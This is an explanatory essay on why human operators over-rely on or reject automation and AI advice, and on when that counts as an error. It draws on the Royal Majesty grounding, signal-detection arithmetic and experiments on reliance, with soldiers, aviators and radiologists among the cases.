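# Why operators reject or over-rely on automation, and when that counts as an error

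## What misuse and disuse of automation mean

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. Autopilots, alarms, prescribing software and chatbots are examples. In most workplaces a person, the operator, still decides whether to switch the machine on, whether to act on its output and whether to check it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, have found for decades that operators rely on machines they ought to check and reject machines that would do better than they do. But calling either choice a mistake assumes some view of what the operator should be aiming at, and people at work usually have several aims at once.

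### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, divided people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, still draws on these four terms.

Use is the neutral term, and it means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did both. When the ship left Bermuda for Boston on June 9, 1995, its navigator set the autopilot to follow a programmed route. The following night, another officer switched to manual steering because the ship had suddenly swerved.

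The grounding of the passenger ship Royal Majesty is a standard example of misuse, which Parasuraman and Riley define as overreliance on automation. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna separated about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver fell back on dead reckoning, which estimates a position from the last known one using only speed and heading. It signaled the change with a series of chirps lasting one second in all and two small codes on a screen in the chart room, behind the main console. The manufacturer had not programmed the autopilot to detect the change, so the autopilot treated the estimates as satellite positions and stopped correcting for wind and current.

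Nobody on the bridge noticed for some 34 hours. On the last evening the chief officer picked up a buoy on radar, roughly when and where he expected the one marking the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare kept him from confirming it by eye. It was probably a different buoy, about 17 miles to the west, marking a wreck. The second officer, who took over at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master that he had. When lookouts reported high red lights to port and then blue and white water dead ahead, the second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. At 22:25 the ship ran onto a shoal near Nantucket with 1,509 people aboard. Nobody was hurt, and damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB listed the officers' "overreliance on the automated features" of the bridge first.

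Disuse, the opposite failure, is the neglect or underutilisation of automation. Parasuraman and Riley say false alarms are its common cause, and they trace many of those to designers who ignore how rarely the danger occurs. Suppose a dangerous fault is present on one check in a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also goes off on one in a hundred of the checks where nothing is wrong. A thousand checks will then produce about one true alarm and ten false ones. The detector is good by most measures, but its operator will still learn that its alarms are nearly always false. Researchers call the result the "cry wolf" effect, and Parasuraman and Riley collected many incidents in which people ignored an automated warning and disaster followed. Some operators switch the machine off altogether. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) reports that soldiers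 in the Gulf War told interviewers they had done this with their automated systems.

Designers and managers abuse automation when they automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. In January 1996 a train operator on the Washington Metro died in an accident at an end-of-the-line station, one of several accidents that led to a safety review for the Federal Transit Administration (1997). Metro's managers had ruled that trains should stay under automatic control even in bad weather, so the operator could not choose whether to use it. Abuse can also lead to misuse and disuse. The installer of the *Royal Majesty*'s bridge system never connected the GPS receiver to a loud external alarm, although the receiver had a switch for one. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the shipping line, the company had bought none of the training that the autopilot's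 manufacturer offered. The officers misused equipment that the installer and the shipping line had made easy to misuse.

### Whether to use the machine and whether to check it

An operator decides whether to give the machine a task and whether to make the effort to check that it is doing the task properly. The word "reliance" tends to cover both decisions without distinguishing them. If a check finds something, the operator can then follow the machine's recommendation or override it.

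On the *Royal Majesty* the first decision is hard to fault. The navigation system had performed reliably for three and a half years, and steering a fixed course across 500 miles of open ocean suits an autopilot. The officers failed at the second. The ship carried a separate receiver for Loran-C, a land-based radio navigation system, and at the site of the grounding it showed the correct position. The chief officer testified that he had compared the two receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship already being many miles off its track, and the NTSB concluded that nobody had been deliberately cross-checking.

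The officers relied on two checks, neither of which could have exposed the fault. On the master's orders they plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the positions from the GPS, so the chart agreed with the electronic map however far the ship had drifted. They also trusted an alarm that would sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 metres. But once the GPS had fallen back on dead reckoning, both positions came from the same speed and heading instruments and could hardly differ.

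An operator who overrides everything will catch all of the machine's errors but also throw away all of its correct work. Some experiments on AI advice therefore score people both on accepting advice when it is right and on overriding it when it is wrong. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* concludes that a test that rewards catching errors must also reward leaving correct output alone.

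### Automation bias, complacency and algorithm aversion

Three other terms in the same literature are better kept distinct from misuse and disuse, though writers often treat them as synonyms for one or the other.

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka coined "automation bias" in 1996 for the habit of using a machine's output as a mental shortcut, or "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can produce two kinds of error, which *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* illustrates with software that warns clinicians about dangerous drug combinations. A clinician makes an omission error by missing a problem because no alert appeared, and a commission error by following a wrong alert, perhaps withholding a medicine the patient needs.

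Automation bias is a way of reaching a decision, while misuse is a judgement about the decision itself, so either can occur without the other. If the software is nearly always right, a clinician who takes the shortcut of following it will usually decide well, and Dzindolet and colleagues accept that relying on the aid in this way will often be appropriate. Some people in human-factors studies made commission errors even after they had viewed the information that would have shown the advice to be wrong, so not every bad decision to follow a machine comes from failing to look.

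Complacency concerns the decision to check. In 1981 Earl Wiener defined it as a state of mind with "a low index of suspicion", but researchers now tend to define it by what the operator does. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, find broad agreement on three elements: a person is monitoring an automated system, monitors it less often than some optimal or normal rate, and performs worse as a result. The third element is a problem because researchers who infer complacency only when someone misses a failure cannot then use it to explain the miss. The alternative is to compare the operator's rate of checking with the optimal rate, so that a ship's officer who checks too rarely counts as complacent even if the ship never leaves its track.

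Checking automation as often as possible is not optimal, either. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, finds that complacency arises when people have several jobs at once and the ones they do by hand draw attention away from the automated one. An operator with several tasks and one reliable machine has good reason to check the machine least. Merritt and colleagues note that this strategy may be rational, although most people use "complacency" as a criticism.

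Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm's advice even when the algorithm is more accurate than one's own judgement. The term comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, which *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) includes in a reading list. The paper's subtitle says that people "erroneously avoid algorithms after seeing them err". Aversion is one of several possible causes of disuse, and operators who have nothing against algorithms may still disuse automation. A soldier may silence an alarm because it has given false alarms all week, and a technician may stay with manual control because changing over is more trouble than it is worth.

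Aversion also may not always involve a false belief, though the word "erroneously" suggests that it does. The reported causes listed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) include a low tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes, which might well be a misjudgement, and ethical concern about automated advice in high-risk decisions, which need not be one. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) applies the term even to people who know that the algorithm is more accurate and reject it anyway, at a material cost to themselves. Researchers now use "algorithm aversion" to cover both appraisal errors, in which people choose the worse option because they misjudge the machine or themselves, and intent errors, in which they knowingly choose the option less likely to succeed at the task.

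### The standard inside the definitions

Nearly all of these terms compare what an operator does with a standard. "Over-rely" and "under-use" imply a right amount of reliance or use, and "suboptimal" monitoring implies an optimum. Dzindolet and colleagues are unusually explicit about how they set their standard. They write that a rational decision maker relies on an automated aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses, and ignores it when ignoring it does. Failing to rely on the aid in the first case is disuse, and relying on it in the second is misuse. They do not say whose gains and losses these are.

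In a laboratory, the experimenter can settle by instruction what participants should try to achieve. In one of their studies, students looked at about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, for three-quarters of a second each. Half the slides contained a camouflaged soldier. After each slide, a computer aid displayed "present" or "absent", and it was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time depending on the group. The experimenters told the students that missing a soldier and reporting one who was not there were equally serious. With that fixed, they measured misuse as the probability that a student erred when the aid had erred, which was 0.27, and disuse as the probability that a student erred when the aid was right, which was 0.13. These measures are rough, since a student who would have missed the soldier without any aid still adds to the misuse score.

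Outside the laboratory, operators usually have other gains and losses to consider. The framework from Dzindolet and colleagues lists fatigue, boredom, competing tasks, money, prestige and penalties among the things that affect whether people rely on a machine. It treats them as causes, some of which push people into misuse or disuse. But each is also a gain or a loss to the operator, so someone trying to maximise gains would count them. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) has a similar tension. It describes overreliance as typically unintentional, yet lists saved time, reduced workload and avoided risk among the influences on reliance. A person who accepts a chatbot's draft unread because it saves an hour may be doing so deliberately.

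Lee and See show the gap most clearly, though they do not remark on it. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve "an individual's goals", but they say misuse and disuse matter because these can compromise safety and profitability, and profit is ordinarily the employer's goal. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who undermined the potential benefits of automation by rejecting automated controllers. Those benefits might not have gone to the operators.

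Even in the *Royal Majesty* case, the second officer's motive is not entirely certain. The shipping line needed him to report the buoy he had failed to see. He had been standing watches alone for less than three weeks and may have had something to lose by admitting the lapse to the master. His explanation, that he had "checked the GPS and was on track", suggests that he simply trusted the display. That is probably correct, though another officer could have told the master the same thing to protect himself.

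The assigned objective is the result that the organisation or experimenter wants from the task. The operator's objective is whatever the operator is trying to achieve, which may include a good reputation, safety from blame or less effort. Misuse is relying on automation when not relying on it would serve the assigned objective better, and disuse is neglecting or rejecting automation when relying on it would serve that objective better. An operator can do either and still be acting sensibly if the analysis has left out a payoff that the operator cares about. Any such case therefore involves three questions: why the operator did it, whether it was rational given what the operator wanted, and who gets to decide that it was an error.

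## When relying on the machine is the better choice

Before calling a choice misuse or disuse, an observer has to work out which option would have served the assigned objective better. The usual method, from decision theory, is to estimate how likely each answer is to be right given what the operator could have known when choosing, weigh each possible error by the harm it would do, and compare the expected harm of following the machine with that of overriding it. A sensible choice can still turn out badly, because the comparison uses only what the operator could have known.

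### When the operator and the aid disagree

Suppose an operator has to judge whether a target is present, as it is in half of all cases. Working alone, the operator is right 80% of the time. A computer aid is right 90% of the time. Each is as accurate when a target is present as when it is absent. Their errors are independent, so the aid is no more likely to be wrong on the cases the operator gets wrong than on any others.

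When the operator and the aid agree, the operator has no choice to make. The aid is right and the operator wrong in 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, of all cases. The operator is right and the aid wrong in 0.1 × 0.8, or 8%. They therefore disagree in 26% of cases, and the aid is right in 18/26, or 69%, of those.

An operator who knows only these averages should follow the aid every time, which gives the same 90% accuracy as the aid working alone. Overriding raises accuracy only if operators can tell which of their own judgements are reliable. Suppose half the cases are clear and half are unclear, and an operator is right in 98% of the clear ones and 62% of the unclear ones, which still averages 80%. If the aid is 90% accurate on both, an operator who overrides it in the clear cases and follows it in the unclear ones will be right 94% of the time. As long as both kinds of error are equally serious, operators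 should override when their confidence in a particular judgement is higher than the aid's accuracy on similar cases.

### What each error costs

Misses and false alarms often aren't equally harmful. Suppose a miss is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, and the operator sees a target where the aid reports none. The chance that the target is there is 8/26, or 31%. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.31 × 10, or about 3.1, for following the aid and 0.69 for overriding it. The operator should override the aid, despite probably being wrong. With these harms, the operator should report a target whenever its probability is above one in eleven.

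The opposite disagreement is easy, since a target that only the aid reports is there 69% of the time. And if neither reports one, the chance of a target is under 3%. So the best policy is to report a target whenever either the operator or the aid does. Here is how it compares with some alternatives:

| Policy | Correct answers | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Operator decides alone | 80% | 1.10 |
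| Toss a coin when the two disagree | 85% | 0.83 |
| Always follow the aid | 90% | 0.55 |
| Report a target if either does | 85% | 0.24 |

The last policy is less accurate than copying the aid but costs less than half as much. An observer who scored only accuracy would call its overrides of the aid disuse, and could cite the 69% of them that were wrong.

Whether the operator should rely on the aid also depends on how common targets are. If fewer than about 18% of cases contain a target, the operator in this example should accept the aid's "absent" even if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, because a sighting by the operator alone is too likely to be a mistake.

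In some jobs, acting on the machine's advice carries more risk than rejecting it. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) concerns ASHAs, community health workers in India, who can ask a chatbot questions. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, so the paper reasons that the system has at worst failed to add value. A worker who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This is a good reason to set a higher bar for following the chatbot, but I would not treat rejection as harmless. If her training would also have led to the wrong dose, rejecting the right answer harms the patient just as much. Weighing these risks also assumes agreement about whose losses count, and operators and employers may not agree.

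### Alarms for rare events

Base rates matter most with alarms. Even a good detector can give mostly false warnings when the event is rare. For example, an alarm might detect 95% of dangerous events and go off falsely in 5% of the checks where nothing is wrong. If the event is present in one check in a thousand, 100,000 checks will include 100 events and produce 95 true alarms and 4,995 false ones, so under 2% of the alarms will be true.

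An operator who finishes reading an instrument before turning to such an alarm may be acting reasonably. Responding at once makes sense if ignoring a real event would do at least 54 times as much harm as an interruption. That is surely true of a fire in an aircraft engine and probably not of a paper jam. Only about one silent check in 19,000 misses an event, so the same operator can be right to rely on the alarm's silence while doubting its warnings.

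Even with better engineering, a large share of warnings can be false. In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) studied how the share of true warnings affects people's response times, and noted that this share is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) raised a similar concern about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Radars had become cheap and reliable and sensors less noisy, but perfect detection of an impending collision remained difficult in practice.

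Designers usually set an alarm's threshold to optimise the alarm's own detection and false-alarm rates, which can leave the alarm and its operator performing less well together than they could. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) modelled the two as detectors watching partly correlated, noisy signals, with the operator examining the evidence after the alarm sounds. The pair's performance was highly sensitive to how the alarm's threshold interacted with the operator's way of monitoring, and the usual setting did not optimise it.

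For example, suppose 10 items in 1,000 are faulty, and missing a fault is a hundred times as bad as a false alarm. A lenient alarm catches 9 of the faults but also flags 99 good items. A strict one catches 7 and flags about 10 good items. If the alarms acted alone, the lenient one would be better. Counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100, its errors total 199, against about 310 for the strict one. But suppose an operator has to inspect whatever the alarm flags and has time for only 20 inspections. With the strict alarm, the operator can inspect every flagged item and find all 7 faults. With the lenient one, 20 inspections chosen at random from the 108 flagged items will find fewer than 2 on average. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, which deals with warnings in aircraft cockpits, cites Sorkin and Woods for the same point, that a human with an alarm may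 do better than the human alone only if the alarm's false-alarm rate is fairly low.

### The soldier-detection experiment

Dzindolet and colleagues ran their soldier-detection experiment with combat identification systems in mind. A gunner uses such a system to send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target, and a returned signal identifies the target as a friend. In the version they published as *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (2001), 91 college students viewed 226 slides with or without an automated aid. The experimenters described the aid as a "contrast detector", a routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. After each slide, the students took as long as they liked to answer and rated their confidence on a five-point scale.

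The misuse score was .27 and the disuse score was .13, a larger gap than chance would be likely to produce (F(1, 65) = 31.43). Misuse scored higher whether the aid was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The team concluded that misuse was more common than disuse.

The team calculated the error rates from a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the required level of confidence changes. The error rate is one minus the area under that curve, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 0. Treating .27 and .13 as ordinary proportions of wrong answers does little harm to the argument that follows.

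The gap between the misuse and disuse scores shows that the aid influenced the students, but not that it influenced them too much. Suppose a student who is right 80% of the time alone always follows the 90% aid. This student errs every time the aid errs and never when it is right, which gives a misuse score of 1 and a disuse score of 0. If the student can't tell good judgements from bad ones, always following the aid is the best available policy, yet it produces the worst possible misuse score. A student who ignores the aid errs 20% of the time whether the aid is right or wrong, so there is no gap.

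If the students formed their own answers, erred independently of the aid, and switched to the aid's answer in a fixed share of disagreements, the published error rates of .27 and .13 imply that they were right about 85% of the time unaided and switched in only about 14% of disagreements. That would be far too little switching for the group with the 90% aid, though it might be too much for the group with the 60% aid, unless those students switched only on slides where they were close to guessing. Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the more reliable aids, and relying equally on a 60% aid and a 90% aid does look like an error.

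Differences in difficulty between slides could also produce a gap. Suppose the student and the aid each err on 2% of easy slides and 30% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, and the student never looks at the aid. The student will err on 28% of the slides that the aid gets wrong and 14% of those it gets right, because the aid's errors fall mostly on hard slides. These figures are very close to the experiment's. This explanation doesn't apply if the experimenters assigned the aid's errors to slides at random, as they may well have done, given that they set its accuracy at three fixed levels.

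*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) estimates how well a person and an aid could have done together. Participants judged whether images of random blue and orange dots contained more blue or more orange. The split was 52% to 48%, and the aid was right 93% of the time. Bartlett and McCarley measured each person's unaided performance and used it to calculate how well seven ways of combining the person's judgement with the aid's would perform.

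The most efficient way to combine the operator's judgment with the aid's is to average the strength of the evidence each has, giving more weight to whichever is better at telling the two colours apart. If the operator is right 80% of the time and the aid 90%, this would give about 94% accuracy. Tossing a coin whenever the two disagree is one of the least efficient ways, and would give 85%.

The participants came closest to the two least efficient models and fell well short of the ideal. That fits earlier studies that Bartlett and McCarley review, in which people leaned towards an aid's answer but less than they should have. It also fits their remark that people with an aid often do worse than they would by relying on whichever is better, their own judgment or the aid's. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference paper on a similar experiment, describes the result as "strong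 automation disuse".

Two similar laboratory tasks have led to opposite conclusions. The tasks differ in some ways, but I suspect much of the disagreement comes from the standard of comparison. Dzindolet and colleagues compared the students' errors on two sets of slides, while Bartlett and McCarley compared their participants' performance with what was achievable. Only the second comparison is relevant to whether people relied on the machine too much or too little.

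### Grading the choice instead of the result

Research on AI advice has the same problem. Its most common definition of appropriate reliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this "outcome-graded" reliance and argue against it. If an AI predicts repayment for two loan applications that are identical in every detail, one borrower may repay and the other default. A loan officer who relied on both predictions would then be right in one case and wrong in the other under this definition, even though the officer had no way to tell the applications apart.

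Fok and Weld prefer a "strategy-graded" definition, under which reliance is appropriate if the person accepts advice when the AI is expected to do better and rejects it otherwise. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and unsure of the answer, with an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is plainly sensible, but if this is the one case in 100,000 that it gets wrong, the outcome-graded definition counts the decision as over-reliance.

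The older definition is still widely used. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 of them, about 45%, used what they call the traditional view, in which a person who ends up with the AI's wrong answer has over-relied. This includes people who had already reached the same wrong answer on their own, and whom the AI may not have influenced. Another 10 used a newer method that records the person's answer before showing the advice and counts only cases where the two differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that reliance cannot be inferred when the first answer and the advice agree. But the newer method still judges reliance by outcome, so it counts anyone who abandons a correct answer for the AI's incorrect one as having relied wrongly, however good the AI's record.

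*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives researchers a way to calculate whether a person's strategy relies on the AI too much or too little. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. It then compares that level with the reliance level of a rational decision maker who sees the case and both recommendations, knows how often each is right in such circumstances, and picks the one with the higher expected payoff. A person over-relies if their level is above the rational decision maker's and under-relies if it is below.

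The rational baseline is the payoff from always following either the operator or the aid, whichever is better overall. The rational benchmark is the payoff from choosing optimally between them in each case. In the example with clear and murky cases, the baseline is 90% and the benchmark is 94%. The rational decision maker follows the aid in about 78% of disagreements.

People can fall short of the benchmark by relying on the AI at the wrong rate, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. They can also rely on it at the right rate but in the wrong cases, which is discrimination loss. Suppose the operator in the example follows the aid in exactly 78% of disagreements but chooses those cases at random. Accuracy falls to about 88%, which is worse than the aid alone, and all of the loss is discrimination loss. Telling this operator to trust the aid less, or warning about over-reliance, would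 not fix the problem, because the operator already relies on the aid at the right rate.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments this way. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law-school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the AI's explanations had made people over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues also found that people relied on the AI more than was optimal, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of their lost performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions.

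In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that consistently outperformed them. Even the rational decision maker gained almost nothing from having the human's opinion, so the experiment had almost no chance of showing a team outperforming the AI alone. In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who recorded their own prediction before seeing the AI's came closer to the appropriate reliance level, but were slightly worse at telling which recommendation to prefer.

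The method is weaker when every case is different, as with written reviews, because nobody can observe how often each recommendation is right in identical circumstances. For their main results, Guo and colleagues treat the recorded outcomes as the true probabilities, which in effect gives the rational decision maker the answers. This brings back some of the hindsight that the definition is supposed to remove, and it probably exaggerates discrimination loss. They report that their conclusions held under a more cautious estimate that grouped similar cases. The framework also assumes a choice between two recommendations, whereas someone estimating a price or a dose can choose a figure in between.

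### When both have the same information

The arithmetic for the 80% operator and the 90% aid assumed independent errors, but in practice the two often work from the same evidence and are wrong in the same cases. Suppose both are wrong in 8% of cases instead of the 2% that independence implies. They then disagree in only 14% of cases, and the aid is right in 86% of those disagreements instead of 69%, which strengthens the case for following it. But when they agree, their answer is only 91% likely to be right, not the 97% that an operator who assumes independence would expect. If errors are serious and checking takes little effort, that difference could determine whether the operator should check.

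Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, study correlation neglect, in which people overlook the overlap between an AI's information and their own. They measure the AI's usefulness by how much it could improve on the decisions a person could make without it, minus a penalty for how that person uses the advice. If the penalty exceeds the possible improvement, the advice makes the person's decisions worse even if it contains real information.

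Suppose a doctor starts with even odds on a disease. A laboratory test favours it by two to one, and the bedside examination counts against it by three to one, which puts the probability at 40%. An AI system then recommends treatment based only on the same laboratory test. A doctor who takes this as fresh evidence counts the test twice, arrives at 57%, and may treat a patient who probably doesn't have the disease. An AI that added a little new information could do the same harm if the double counting outweighed it.

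In the model, the best arrangement depends on the amount of overlap. With little overlap, the AI's advice helps even people who neglect the overlap. With a moderate amount, advice from a weak AI makes these people perform worse, and only a sufficiently capable AI helps them. With a great deal of overlap, the best arrangement is either the human alone or the AI alone.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates what an aid could add by comparing the best payoff obtainable from people's recorded decisions with the best obtainable from those decisions plus the AI's predictions. In the paper's experiment, people improved more over working alone when the AI provided more information that their own decisions lacked. An operator choosing between two aids should therefore consider which one provides more information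 that the operator lacks, which may not be the more accurate one.

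## Misjudging the machine or oneself

An operator who wants what the employer wants can still choose the worse option by misjudging the odds. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, call this an appraisal error. They distinguish it from a recognition error, in which the operator doesn't realise that both options are available, and from an action error (also called an intent error), in which the operator knowingly picks the option with the worse expected outcome.

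### Comparing two estimates

Dzindolet and colleagues describe the appraisal as a comparison in which operators estimate the machine's reliability and their own at the same task, then tend to rely on whichever seems more reliable. Operators never know either true figure, so both estimates can be wrong.

Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time and has an aid that is right 90% of the time. If the operator judges the aid's accuracy correctly but believes their own is 92%, they will reject the aid, which is disuse. They will also reject it if they judge their own accuracy correctly but think the aid is right only 75% of the time. The behaviour is the same in both cases, but in the first the operator needs to learn about their own mistakes, and in the second about the machine. An operator who overrates both by the same amount will still choose correctly.

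Because operators compare the machine's apparent accuracy with their own, improving the machine may not change how much they rely on it. An operator who estimates their own accuracy at 80% has no reason to treat an aid that seems 75% accurate differently from one that seems 60% accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues use this to explain why people relied more on more reliable machines in some experiments but not in others, including their own soldier-detection study. The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since it can fit almost any result unless experimenters measure how accurate operators think both they and the machine are.

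Dzindolet and colleagues expect operators to overestimate their own ability. They cite findings from other areas of social psychology that people exaggerate their share of a group's work, overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time, and go into negotiations overconfident. These findings make the same bias likely among operators but don't show how large it is.

### Expecting a nearly perfect machine

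Before operators have worked with a machine, they have to judge it by what they think machines are generally like. In one experiment, Dzindolet and colleagues told students that they would get help spotting soldiers on 200 slides. Half expected the help to come from a computer routine and half from a previous participant. The experimenters told both groups that the aid was not perfect, then asked how many errors it would make. On average, the students predicted 14.19 errors from the computer and 46.17 from the person, or about 93% accuracy for the computer and 77% for the person.

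Expectations like these could easily lead to misuse at first. A student who knows they are right 80% of the time should follow an aid they expect to be right 93% of the time. If the aid is right only 70% of the time, following it makes the student's answers worse, although the choice was sensible given that expectation.

An aid that makes 20 errors in 200 slides has done worse than the students expected of a computer but much better than they expected of a person. The same record would therefore lower their opinion of a computer and raise their opinion of a person. This fits the 2015 experiments in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described algorithm aversion. People who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

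Disappointment alone doesn't explain disuse, though. A student who expected the aid to be 93% accurate and finds it is 90% accurate should still follow it if the student is right only 80% of the time. To reject it, the student must either overreact to its errors or overestimate the accuracy of his or her own answers.

Operators without feedback can easily make both mistakes at once. In the example with the 80% operator and the 90% aid, the two disagree in 26% of cases if their errors are independent. An operator who assumes their own answers are always right will count every disagreement as the aid's error and estimate its accuracy at 74%, although the aid is right in most of those disagreements. An operator who initially expected 93% accuracy now seems to have good evidence that the aid is unreliable, and has not discovered any of their own errors.

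Other people's opinions can also change the estimate. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller in which people responded more slowly to an alarm that had given false warnings. Gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. It made people respond faster by giving them a less accurate picture of the alarm, and whether that was an improvement depends on how much harm a missed warning would do.

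### Trust and self-confidence

Researchers often measure an operator's view of a machine by asking how much the operator trusts it. Lee and See call trust well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do, overtrust when it exceeds that, and distrust when it falls short. They also ask how specific trust is, since an operator may have good reason to trust one function of a machine and not another.

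In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray studied operators' trust in automation together with their self-confidence. Participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could switch each of the plant's three subsystems between manual and automatic control at any time. One subsystem failed periodically in either mode. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in controlling the plant by hand.

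*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) reports four experiments with a plant of this kind. Trust changed gradually, and a fault affected it over several trials. Trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the automatic controllers. A statistical model that combined the two with each operator's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. Operators also monitored the automation more often when they distrusted it.

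Trust and self-confidence explain only part of those high percentages. The individual biases matched operators' general attitudes to automation, and models of this type also predict behaviour partly from earlier behaviour. Describing the experiments, Dzindolet and colleagues emphasise that participants rarely changed a subsystem's mode of control during a session, even after it failed. Some people tended to use manual control and others automation, and such habits make behaviour easier to predict.

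Later results are mixed. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used a similar simulation and found that operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and that trust and use were strongly correlated. FORRT, a network that promotes reproducible research, lists one attempt to replicate the study, from 2021, and records it as a failure because its data patterns were inconsistent with the original ones.

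Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, found no link between trust in automation and use of it among 17 US Army aviators, who had flown about 2,200 hours on average. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators performed four simulated tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, handling communications and monitoring systems. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when a drop in their performance triggered a prompt. The automation was about 70% reliable in two trials and 90% in the other two.

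Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general attitude to automation, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this system. Those with a more favourable general attitude trusted the system more. But neither score predicted how long they left the automation on, whether they started it themselves or whether they accepted a prompt.

The type of task predicted much better whether the aviators would use the automation. On each task, the 17 aviators together had 68 opportunities to start it unprompted. They did so 59 times for resource management and 51 times for tracking, but only 25 times for communications and 24 for system monitoring. They were also more likely to accept a prompt to use it when they reported a heavy workload. There was no significant difference between automation that was 70% reliable and automation that was 90% reliable,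 and Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough.

These results cast doubt on predicting reliance from a trust questionnaire, but they don't refute the idea that operators compare the machine with themselves. With 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Ranes and colleagues did not measure the aviators' confidence in doing the tasks by hand, so half of the comparison is missing. The questionnaire also produced only one score for the whole system after each trial, and a single score can't explain why the same aviator would hand over tracking but keep communications. Lee and See had already cautioned that trust guides reliance without completely determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

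### How radiologists combine evidence

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured people's judgements more directly. They asked 227 professional radiologists to examine chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients and mark on a slider how likely each possible abnormality was. Depending on the experimental setup, the radiologists saw the X-ray alone or with the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, or both. The AI, a 2019 model called CheXpert, used only the X-ray. Many of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

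Most of the radiologists saw each patient once, but 33 assessed the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats to let their memories fade. Another 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Agarwal and colleagues could therefore compare the same radiologist's estimates for the same patient with and without the AI.

On the two broad categories of abnormality in the main analysis, the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The best combination of a radiologist's estimate and the AI's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. Seeing the AI's predictions reduced the average gap between the radiologists' estimates and the AI's by 18%, but it did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, brought their estimates about 4% closer to the specialists' answer.

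The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the radiologist was unsure, or when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent. They reduced accuracy when the radiologist was already confident that nothing was there, or when the AI was unsure. Someone who weighed the predictions correctly would not, on average, do worse after seeing them.

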